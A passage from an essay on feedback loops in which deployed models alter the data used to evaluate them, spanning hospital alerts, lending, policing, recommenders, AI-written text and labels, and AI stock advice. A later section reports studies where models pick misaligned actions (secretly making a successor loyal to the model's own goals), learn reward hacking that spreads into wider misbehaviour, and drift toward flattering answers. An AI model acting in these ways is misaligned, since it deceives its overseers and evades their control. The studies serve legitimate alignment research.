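These are large losses for so few changed records, and successful treatment may not explain all of them. The simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients predicted to survive, so that 1% of those correctly predicted to survive died instead. If 10% of patients die and the model catches 90% of those deaths, a 5% effective intervention rate prevents four to five deaths per 1,000 patients, while the assumed neglect causes about four. The deaths from neglect may be especially misleading to a model, because they happen to patients who looked healthy.

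One model can also distort the data used to build another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first used a model to predict kidney injury and later built one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the later model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the hospital prevented half of the injuries that the kidney model correctly predicted, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the records. The later model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The later model's developers might not know about the kidney model, and testing on a random split of their data would not reveal its effect.

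The study's final version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), an article in a newsletter for physicians, reports its main results. Retraining the death model once reduced its specificity by 9–39%, and earlier use of the kidney model reduced the later death model's specificity by 8–15%. When a hospital ran both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%, because acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition and can make the other prediction out of date.

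The simulations don't show how often alarms change outcomes. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports field data on this from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Since October 2020 the hospital has used a model called CHARTwatch to warn staff when patients on its medical wards are likely to deteriorate. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveying clinicians in real time and reviewing the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act when they agreed.

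The researchers then simulated retraining. An effective intervention rate of about 10% best matched the hospital, and at that rate each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%. The changes added up over repeated retraining.

This is much milder than Vaid and colleagues' result, even though the intervention rate was twice the 5% in their simulation. The two studies used different patients, outcomes and models, and Vaid and colleagues also assumed some neglect. The gap suggests that results from one simulated hospital are a poor guide to another. The true intervention rate in Toronto is also hard to know. A clinician or chart reviewer can see that a patient was treated after an alert and recovered, but has to guess whether the patient would have deteriorated without treatment. With only 100 alerts, a few wrong guesses could change the estimate considerably.

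### The loans nobody made

In the hospital examples, the records contain an outcome for every patient, but a bank's records have no outcomes for the applicants it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a bank's model sorts 3,000 applicants into three equal bands, with predicted default rates of 5%, 20% and 40%. The bank lends to people in the two safer bands, who default at the predicted rates, and refuses everyone in the third. The model's AUC on the loans the bank made is 0.67.

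The model's AUC on all 3,000 applicants depends on how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted. If 40% would have, as predicted, the AUC is 0.73, and the test on approved loans makes the model look worse than it is because it leaves out the people who are easiest to identify as risky. If only 5% would have, the AUC is 0.50, and the bank has turned away 1,000 people who were as reliable as its best customers. The held-out score is 0.67 in both cases, and adding more approved loans to the test would only make that estimate more precise.

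Letting loan officers make exceptions for some high-risk applicants can produce more misleading data than refusing them all. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in the riskiest band would default. Officers interview them all and lend to the 100 who seem most dependable, of whom only 10 default. The records now show a 10% default rate for the band. A model retrained on these records will predict 10%, and its prediction will match the held-out records. If the bank then drops the interviews and lends to the whole band, 40% will default. The officers' reasons for choosing borrowers were never recorded, so the model applied those borrowers' default rate to everyone in the band.

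These gaps can grow with each round of retraining. Fybish and Susnjak describe a "sampling feedback loop", a category in Pagan and colleagues' classification, in which a model's decisions change how many people from each group appear in later data. In extreme cases, a group disappears from the training data.

### Crime where the police look

Police forces have a similar problem, because they record more crime in the places they patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) mathematically analysed a system that sends patrols wherever officers have found crime before. As Adam and colleagues summarise the result, if one area has even slightly more crime than another and the system counts only crimes that officers discover, it will eventually send every patrol to that area.

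Suppose patrols find a crime 60% of the time in the north of a city and 50% of the time in the south. With equal patrolling, about 55% of the recorded crimes would come from the north. Each district starts with 10 recorded crimes, and the system sends each patrol to a district with a probability equal to that district's share of all records so far. If luck played no part, the north would have 61% of the records after about 430 patrols and 72% after about 6,150. Its share would keep rising towards 100%, although the real difference between the districts never changed.

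A held-out test would support the system at every stage, because if 72% of the records come from the north, about 72% of a random sample of them will too.

Finding the error requires a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where the police went. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, built one for drug offences in Oakland, California, by combining a national survey of drug use with the city's population data. They then ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on real police records. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to poor and non-white neighbourhoods where the police had already recorded many drug offences. When they assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the algorithm focused even more on those neighbourhoods.

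Lum and Isaac used real police records but simulated the deployment, so their study shows what the algorithm would have recommended in Oakland, not what officers did with such recommendations. Their reference measure is also an estimate, because people don't always answer survey questions about drug use truthfully. But any errors in it don't come from where the police chose to patrol, so it can reveal a bias that a held-out sample of arrests can't.

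### Recommendations and what people would have chosen

Recommendation systems affect what people choose and which choices appear in the records. A film site usually has records of what its users watched, but not of what they would have watched if it had recommended something else.

Suppose 1,000 people use the site, and half prefer film X and half prefer film Y. The site puts X at the top of everyone's page. All 500 people who prefer X watch it, and so do 300 of those who prefer Y, because it is the first thing they see. The other 200 find Y for themselves.

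The site now tests two models on a random sample of its viewing records. One predicts that everybody will watch X and is right 80% of the time. The other correctly identifies each person's favourite film and predicts that they will watch it, but is right 70% of the time, because 300 of the 1,000 people watched something else. If the site picks the model with the higher score, it will keep recommending X to everyone. If it instead picked the other model and put each person's favourite at the top, all 1,000 could watch the film they prefer, and that model would then be right every time.

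Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this kind of feedback in communities of users, with recommendation systems that learned from choices users had made after seeing earlier recommendations. Users' behaviour became more alike than it needed to be, without a matching gain in how much they liked what they chose. The researchers could measure this loss directly because they had set each simulated user's preferences. A real site has only its viewing records, which don't distinguish someone who watched a video because it was at the top of the page from someone who loves it.

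## How do language models enter the texts, labels and human baselines used to test them?

A film site knows what it recommended and to whom, but someone who tests a language model on recent essays, or on labels from paid annotators, usually has no record of who used a chatbot. Researchers have had to estimate chatbot use indirectly, for example by counting words or logging keystrokes. Their estimates matter for a test's inputs, its labels and which cases testers get to observe.

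### How much new writing comes from models?

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, some words, such as "delves", became much more common in biomedical abstracts. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) used this increase to calculate a lower bound on the share of abstracts written with a model's help.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the minimum and applied it to 1.19 million open-access papers. Let h be the share of human-written abstracts that contain some word, m the share of model-assisted abstracts that contain it, and β the share of abstracts that are model-assisted. The share of all abstracts that contain the word is then

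q = (1 − β)h + βm

which gives

β = (q − h) / (m − h)

The researchers estimate h, the share of abstracts that would contain a word without models' help, by extending the word's 2018–2022 trend forward. They can't observe m, the share of model-assisted abstracts that contain it, but m is at most 1. If q is the share of all abstracts that contain the word, then β, the share that models helped write, is at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with 33% on the old trend, so models must have helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of all abstracts that month.

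That figure is too low if many model-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers containing any word from a long list, since nearly every model-assisted paper should contain at least one. By this measure, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of a model's help in December 2025. The estimate for full papers in 2023 was 19%. A paper counts even if its authors used a model for a single paragraph. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

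Liang and colleagues, among others, instead measure m directly by having a model write sample texts, so the result depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two such studies estimated the share at 18% and 35% for the same set of computer science abstracts.

Counting words has a different weakness, because it relies on h, a guess about how people would write today without help. If people have picked up the word "these" from reading model-written text, and 40% of unaided abstracts now contain it, the minimum falls from 25% to 17%. Holzwarth and colleagues think such changes in people's own writing are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. Their estimate fits a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of researchers said they used models for help with writing.

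People seem to pick up words from chatbots. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 824,634 podcast episodes that appeared to be unscripted, since speakers can't paste a chatbot's sentences into live conversation. They compared the use of each word that ChatGPT favours with that of a mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above the comparison 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below the comparison, perhaps because people saw the word as a sign of AI writing. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

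The same researchers had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". Three minutes later, participants describing new pictures on their own used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. This is good evidence that people copy a chatbot's words for a few minutes, and the podcasts suggest that some words last much longer. Text that people write without a chatbot may therefore still show chatbots' influence.

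AI-generated text also appears to have entered peer reviews. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and on reviews they had a model write. They ran it on later reviews from the journal *Nature Communications* and from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The detector flagged almost no reviews from 2022 or 2023 as AI-generated, but it flagged 12% of the journal's reviews and 20% of the conference's in 2025. The near-zero early figures suggest that it rarely mistakes human reviews for AI-generated ones. But all its AI-generated training examples came from one model, so it may miss reviews written with others.

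Bradley Emi of Pangram, a company that sells detection software, reached a similar figure for the 2026 conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) also reports some AI involvement, including editing, in more than half of the reviews. As a check, Emi ran the detector on reviews from 2022, and it classed none as fully AI-generated.

### Tests built from fresh text and code

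Testers look for new text because old tests leak into training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that one common training corpus was contaminated with 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test. AIME-2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, was absent from older corpora, but 10% of it appeared in a web crawl from January 2025. A test built from last month's writing avoids this problem but will contain more machine-written text than one built from writing from 2021.

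Machine-written text tends to be easier for models to predict, so its presence in test data could change the results of tests that score a model on the probability it gives each actual next word. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) mentions research that uses this predictability to detect machine-written code.

Suppose model M has an average penalty of 3.0 on human prose and 2.0 on its own prose, while a rival, R, has penalties of 2.9 on human prose and 2.6 on M's. R predicts human writing better. But if M wrote 30% of the fresh text, M's average penalty is 2.70 and R's is 2.81, so M looks better. M ranks ahead of R whenever it wrote more than one-seventh of the text. It remains a conjecture that this happens in real tests, because the studies above estimate how much text models write, not how that text changes a ranking.

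Code may have the same problem. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that by the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions that American developers contributed to GitHub, and about 12% of those from developers in China. They based these estimates on a classifier trained to distinguish human-written functions, mostly from 2018, from AI-written ones, which it did with an AUC of 0.96. To create the AI-written functions, they had one model describe the human-written functions and a second model write new ones from the descriptions.

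Since then, many programmers have begun giving whole tasks to coding agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed traces of their use by mid-October 2025.

Dropping every change made from a known bot account would miss nearly all of this code. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million code repositories for several kinds of trace left by coding agents. They identified 850,157 changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by October 2025, and only 3.3% of these came from its bot account. They found most of the others through signatures in the notes that accompany each change. Some agents leave almost no trace in individual changes, so nobody knows the full number.

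Many coding tests take a bug from a public project and use the project's own checks to decide whether a model has fixed it. If an agent wrote those checks, a similar agent might pass them more easily because it makes the same assumptions, though this is a conjecture.

### How copied labels can reverse a ranking

Most tests also need reference answers, and researchers often pay people online to provide or judge them. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers this way. Of those 100, 58 had done so to evaluate the output of models, and 44 had noticed people using language models to answer. Six of the 44 had left such answers in their data without marking them. (Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

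The share of crowd workers who use language models depends heavily on where researchers recruit them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a model for a text summarisation task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey in mid-2025 and flagged 84% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk for using a model, but only 8% of 50 people on Prolific. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, although a drop from four people to none could easily be chance.

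Xu and Malkin relied on signs such as pasted text and couldn't confirm that anyone had used a model. A person they flagged may have asked a chatbot only to correct their grammar. These studies also concern written answers. Copying may be rarer when a worker only has to tick "yes" or "no", because asking a chatbot takes longer than guessing. But if the annotation software displays a model's suggestion, the worker can copy it without having to ask a chatbot.

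Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Model M gets 800 right and model R gets 850 right, and their errors are independent. The annotators copy M's answers on 400 random questions and answer the other 600 correctly themselves.

M matches all 400 copied labels and 80% of the 600 correct ones, so it scores 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. R matches 510 of the 600 correct labels. On the copied labels, R agrees with M when both are right (0.80 × 0.85) or both are wrong (0.20 × 0.15), which happens 71% of the time. That adds 284 matches, so R scores about 79%.

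Only 80 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, so a perfect model would score 92%, but M has gone from five points behind to almost nine points ahead. It takes the lead once annotators copy about 15% of the labels.

| How annotators label the questions | M's score | R's score |
|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 80% | 85% |
| 40% copied from M at random | 88% | 79% |
| 40% copied from M, all on the hardest questions | 96% | 79% |
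| 40% copied from M at random, but R errs only where M does | 88% | 89% |

The third row assumes that people ask for help mainly on hard questions, and that M is right on 60% of the hardest 400 questions and R on 70%, with the same overall accuracy as before. M's worst answers then become the reference answers, and its lead grows to 17 points.

In the last row, R stays just ahead because it agrees with M on 95% of the questions. Copied labels therefore do the most damage to a rival whose mistakes differ from M's. Having two people label each question won't always reveal the copying, because two people who copy the same wrong answer will agree.

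Peer review may provide a real example. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) compared an AI system's manuscript scores with the decisions on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Georgantas founded the company that sells the system. The scores distinguished accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.82. But according to Emi's analysis, AI wrote about a fifth of that conference's reviews, so the decisions used to test the system were partly the work of other language models.

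Georgantas acknowledges reviewers' use of chatbots and treats it as a limit on how closely the scores could match the reviewers' ratings. It could also have made the match closer, if the system and the chatbots rate the same papers highly. On a subset of 100 papers, a one-paragraph prompt to the system's underlying model reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the full system. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the model's general preferences, which other chatbots may share. Recalculating the AUC for papers whose reviews all look human-written would help show whether shared preferences raised it.

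Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that AI-written reviews gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human-written reviews. Emi concludes that reviewers are letting chatbots judge the papers, because help with wording alone wouldn't change the scores. But reviewers who rely on chatbots might be more lenient anyway. Papers had about four reviews each, so even if AI causes the whole difference, one AI-written review would raise a paper's average by less than 0.1.

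### When the judge is a model

Some tests use a language model instead of human annotators to grade answers. This is a problem if the model is biased toward its own answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated its own responses higher than human judges did. The comparison with human judges matters because a model's high ratings of its own answers could also mean that the answers are good.

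GPT-4 also preferred text to which it assigns a high probability. If this causes the bias, a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them. It would also favour other models that write similarly, and perhaps people who have picked up the style.

Emi found the opposite pattern at ICLR, where papers containing more AI-written text got lower scores. This isn't strong evidence against self-preference, because people wrote many of those reviews, and authors who leave the writing to a model may also have done weaker research.

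Self-preference is easier to deal with than secret copying because testers know which model is the judge and can try another. But to measure the bias, they need human ratings for comparison. If the human raters consult a chatbot, their ratings will move towards the model's and the bias will look smaller than it is.

### Developers who won't work without AI

To measure how much AI helps people, researchers need to know how well those people perform without it. This has become difficult in programming, as METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found when it tried to repeat one of its own studies.

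In METR's original study, from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR began a new study that August with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. As before, developers submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one.

By then, a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30–50% told METR that they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another didn't finish any of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI.

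Random assignment can't correct for this, because METR could only randomise the tasks that developers submitted. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, while the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the study will find a saving of only 10%. The withheld tasks are missing from the data, like the loans a bank never made, but here the developers decide what is missing.

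METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had returned from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger but calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much larger. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off taking part, though it believes higher expectations of AI were the main deterrent. The study is good evidence that developers withheld tasks, but it is unknown how much this biased the result.

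METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving all developers the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. That would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join.

People may also get worse at working without AI, which would make it look more useful. A programmer who has relied on an agent for a year might be slower without it than before, so the same agent would seem to save more time. This is a conjecture, and METR's study wasn't designed to detect such an effect.

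Crowd workers who secretly use AI can distort human baselines. Suppose people score 70% on a test without AI and a model scores 90%. If half the workers hired to set the human baseline paste in the model's answers, the "human" score will be 80%, and the model's lead will appear to be 10 points instead of 20.

### Writing about AI becomes training data

Some tests check for behavior such as deceiving people or trying to avoid being shut down. People have written a great deal of fiction and research about AI systems doing these things, and developers train later models on that writing. If this training makes the models more likely to misbehave, warnings about AI could help cause the behavior they describe.

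Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version was given documents in which AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other was given documents in which they behaved well.

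Each model then answered thousands of questions that described a situation and offered two actions. One was "misaligned", such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. These are the percentages of misaligned choices:

| Training text | Questions the artificial documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
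| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The first column of results is hard to interpret because the researchers generated thousands of documents about situations like the one in each question. Some of the change may therefore be more like the effect of a leaked test than a change in general behaviour. In the second column, which avoids this problem, the documents about good behaviour still had a large effect, but those about bad behaviour had none.

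The filtered model provides the best evidence that existing writing about AI affects these tests, because its score fell on both sets of questions without any artificial documents. But the filter flagged about 9% of the original training text, including general discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show which writing mattered.

Tice and colleagues gave each model the further training that developers normally use to make models helpful and safe, then instructed it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary version then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the version trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The version trained with bad examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary one, although adding bad examples only late in training caused a lasting increase in misalignment. The researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written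 options is very different from acting in the world.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied models that learned to exploit flaws in how their training tasks were scored and then began misbehaving in other ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added training documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad in general.

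Both experiments measured how documents written or selected by researchers change a model's behaviour. Reports about today's deployed models may change how their successors perform on the same tests, but this is still a conjecture.

Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, propose a similar loop for flattery. They collected the results of personality questionnaires for 31 models from 2020 to 2025 and combined them into a score from 0 to 1 for socially desirable answers. The score rose by about 0.047 a year. They attribute this rise to developers rewarding agreeable answers during training, and to those answers then filling the conversations used to train the next models.

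The explanation for the measured rise is a conjecture. If developers reward agreeable answers more each year, the score could rise even if no model's output entered another model's training data. Newer models may also be better at identifying the answer a questionnaire treats as desirable. Cadei and Internò accept that companies' limited documentation may hide other causes.

### Model collapse and the missing rare cases

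An earlier worry was that training models on other models' output would make each generation worse than the last. According to Cadei and Internò, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models can "collapse" when developers repeatedly train them on earlier models' output, mainly because rare cases disappear.

Suppose 1 in 100 medical records describes a rare disease, and a developer trains each new model on 100 records generated by the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 records describes the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those records can't generate records of it.

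This depends on new data replacing the old. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the original data and adding to them, so the rare cases remain available, but human data can still become a small part of the total. Cadei and Internò expect the supply of new human data to stay roughly constant while the amount of model-influenced data multiplies. If a collection starts with one unit of human data and gains another each round, while models add 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 units, human data make up about 16% of the collection after five rounds.

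A held-out test drawn from the later data may not reveal the loss. A model that is right about every patient except those with the rare disease will score 99% on the original records, but 100% on later records in which the disease no longer appears. Experiments have shown collapse, but its effect on the tests developers use today is conjecture.

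## Do AI forecasts and AI advice already bring about what they predict?

Language models have clearly changed some of the text and labels that people use to test them. It is harder to show that they have changed the events they forecast. Suppose a chatbot predicts that a share will fall, and it falls. The forecast caused this only if people read it, some of them sold because of it, and their selling pushed the price down. So each case requires evidence that people use the model, that using it changes what they do, and that this change moves outcomes towards the prediction. These three conditions correspond roughly to the generic, effective and Barnesian levels in MacKenzie's classification.

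### Trading signals from news headlines

Many stock market investors already use generative AI. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 40% of retail investors (people trading their own money) said they used it to help them decide. Frank Ecker, Li, Li and Wu found that people asked one large Chinese AI service over 1.7 million questions about shares in the first half of 2024. Some hedge funds use generative AI too. According to *Generative AI and Asset Management*, funds that adopted it earned abnormal returns 2–4 percentage points a year higher than those that didn't.

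Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested whether trading on a model's reading of the news would be profitable. In the latest version of the paper, they asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 American companies were good or bad for each company's share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. For news that came out while the market was closed, they simulated buying the shares with good news at the next opening, selling short those with bad news, and closing every position at the end of the day. The simulated trades earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. A cost of 0.2% for opening and closing each position would have eliminated the profit.

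The strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return divided by how much the returns vary) fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang think investors' growing use of language models may explain the decline, but they call the evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions could have contributed.

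The timing supports them less than it seems to. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, so the largest drop happened almost entirely before investors could have traded on either. The estimates are also imprecise. A Sharpe ratio calculated from one quarter of daily returns has a standard error of about 2, and one from five months about 1.6, so the fall between 2022 and early 2024, the part that ChatGPT could explain, might easily be chance.

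If adoption did cause some of the decline, the same trades made GPT-4's verdicts fit opening prices better but predict later returns worse. Suppose a headline justifies a 2% rise. Without AI, the share rises 1.5% at the opening and the other 0.5% during the day. If enough people ask a chatbot and buy immediately, it rises 2% at the opening and then stays there. Anyone who buys after the opening on GPT-4's verdict of "good news" then earns nothing, because other traders have already competed away the profit, much as they did with published stock predictors.

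In both cases, though, the share ends the day up 2%. The verdict was right because of the news, and people's use of it only changed how quickly the price moved. If advice instead pushed a price to a level the news didn't justify, the price should later move back.

### What happens when ChatGPT goes down?

ChatGPT outages let researchers look for the tool's effect on trading, because investors suddenly lose access at times unrelated to the market. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell significantly during outages, especially for companies that had just released news. An account from Singapore Management University, where the study was done, mentions eight major outages.

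He used 21 ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024, which lasted between 16 minutes and six and a half hours. For each share, he compared every five-minute interval in an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, retail trading volume was 5.6% lower and the number of retail trades was 6.3% lower, falling from about 65 per interval to 61. When he repeated the comparison as if each outage had happened a day earlier, he found no reliable difference. This is good evidence that some people trade differently when they have access to ChatGPT.

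They also seem to trade more alike. Indirect measures of disagreement between investors rose during outages, and shares moved together less. A single common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% in normal times.

He then looked for price reversals. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling predicted price falls over the next 15 minutes, followed by a recovery within three to five days. This pattern disappeared during outages. If ChatGPT's answers contributed to the selling, a pessimistic answer would have looked right after 15 minutes but wrong once the price recovered.

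The evidence for that condition is weak. The differences between outages and normal times are borderline (most of the t-statistics are about 1.8, below the usual standard of 2), and retail buying showed no such reversal. He also doesn't know what people asked ChatGPT or what it answered, so the study can't show that the selling followed the advice.

Both outage studies find that prices fluctuated less when ChatGPT was down, but their interpretations are opposite. Cheng and colleagues think informed traders had lost a useful tool, and report that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. He thinks the outages interrupted a source of shared mistakes. Each could be right at a different level of adoption. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* estimates that the gains in market efficiency peaked about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's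 launch. In its theoretical model, wider use brings more information into prices but also makes traders' errors more correlated.

### Italy's ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, and the ban lasted longer than any of the outages. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts' use of AI had dropped.

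So the analysts were using AI, and losing it changed how much they produced. The 9% figure is weak evidence on whether forecasts come true, because investors may have expected the exposed companies to become less productive.

The ban results also don't fully agree with the outage results. The gap between buying and selling prices widened during the ban, but He found that it narrowed during outages. The outage paper also mentions a study by Even-Tov and colleagues in which the ban increased the correlation across investors' holdings. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT makes investors act alike, although holdings over several weeks may behave differently from trades made within minutes.

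### Do AI traders copy each other?

Some investors may let a model trade for them, which leaves them no chance to ignore its advice. Regulators worry that such models would herd, or follow the crowd and disregard their own information. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested four language models in an experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals. An asset starts at a price of 50, and news may change its value to 0 or 100. Informed traders get a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and they can see what earlier traders did. When traders were unsure whether there had been any news, the professionals herded in about 6% of their decisions and the models in none.

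This wasn't because the models had reasoned better. In one round, most earlier traders had bought and the price had reached 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would have bought in the first case and sold in the second. But with the earlier purchases counted as evidence, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying was right either way. When Hansen and Lee guided the models towards profit-maximising decisions, they herded 47% of the time.

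Each trader in this experiment had a separate signal, but thousands of real investors can paste the same headline into the same chatbot and so act alike without copying each other. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios to measure how similar their responses would be. After removing the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain, they found that the remainders were correlated across models, and more strongly for more capable ones.

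This matters because averaging only removes independent errors. If each of N traders has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two traders' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Only the second term shrinks as more traders join. Ross and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such traders would remove only about half of the variance.

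They then simulated a market in which the traders could see an estimate of the asset's true value. Adding AI traders brought the price closer to that value. But when the researchers gave every trader the same eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high, the traders sold. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. Anyone who checked the comments against the market price would probably have concluded that they were at least partly right. However, the comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, and real investors rarely all read the same commentary.

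### Everyone gets the same advice

Real chatbots give very similar investment advice. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed shares between February and November 2026. When all three models gave a call on the same share, all three calls were "buy" more than 95% of the time, even after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent advisers. Some of this correlation arises simply because advisers who always say "buy" are right or wrong together, however they reach their answers.

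Three popular models were almost unanimously optimistic about technology shares, but their advice was not enough to keep prices up. Between 7 October and 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq-100 index fell by 19.7% and Nvidia fell by 47.1%. The falls might have been worse without the advice, and Zhang didn't measure how many investors received or followed similar calls.

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, warns that when many models trade on the same false signal, their trades can make it look valid for a while. Bad advice would be the best test of this, because if prices moved as it predicted, the quality of the advice couldn't explain the move. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, found recurring reasoning failures in the recommendations of four chatbots, including financial misconceptions and reliance on outdated information.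 They tested whether the recommendations were reliable, but not whether prices moved when people followed them.

Without such a test, researchers can easily mistake AI output that reflects the market for output that moves it. Ecker and his co-authors found a correlation between the tone of a chatbot's answers about a share and the share's abnormal return on the same day. Wu, one of the co-authors, told CUHK Business School that the answers reflect existing market sentiment and don't independently influence trading, although users who trust them might act on them and push the price up. The same problem affects research on social media. In *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written posts on the unmoderated forum r/WallStreetBets amplified uninformed trading. But people there turned to AI when retail investors were already buying heavily, so some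 of the posts may have been a response to that enthusiasm. On Seeking Alpha, a curated site, AI-written content helped prices reflect information.

### AI forecasters and the prices they help to set

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. These prices are a natural benchmark for AI forecasters. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models with the market and found that seven beat it on questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes AI agents that search the web for news and forecasts, then trade on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket.

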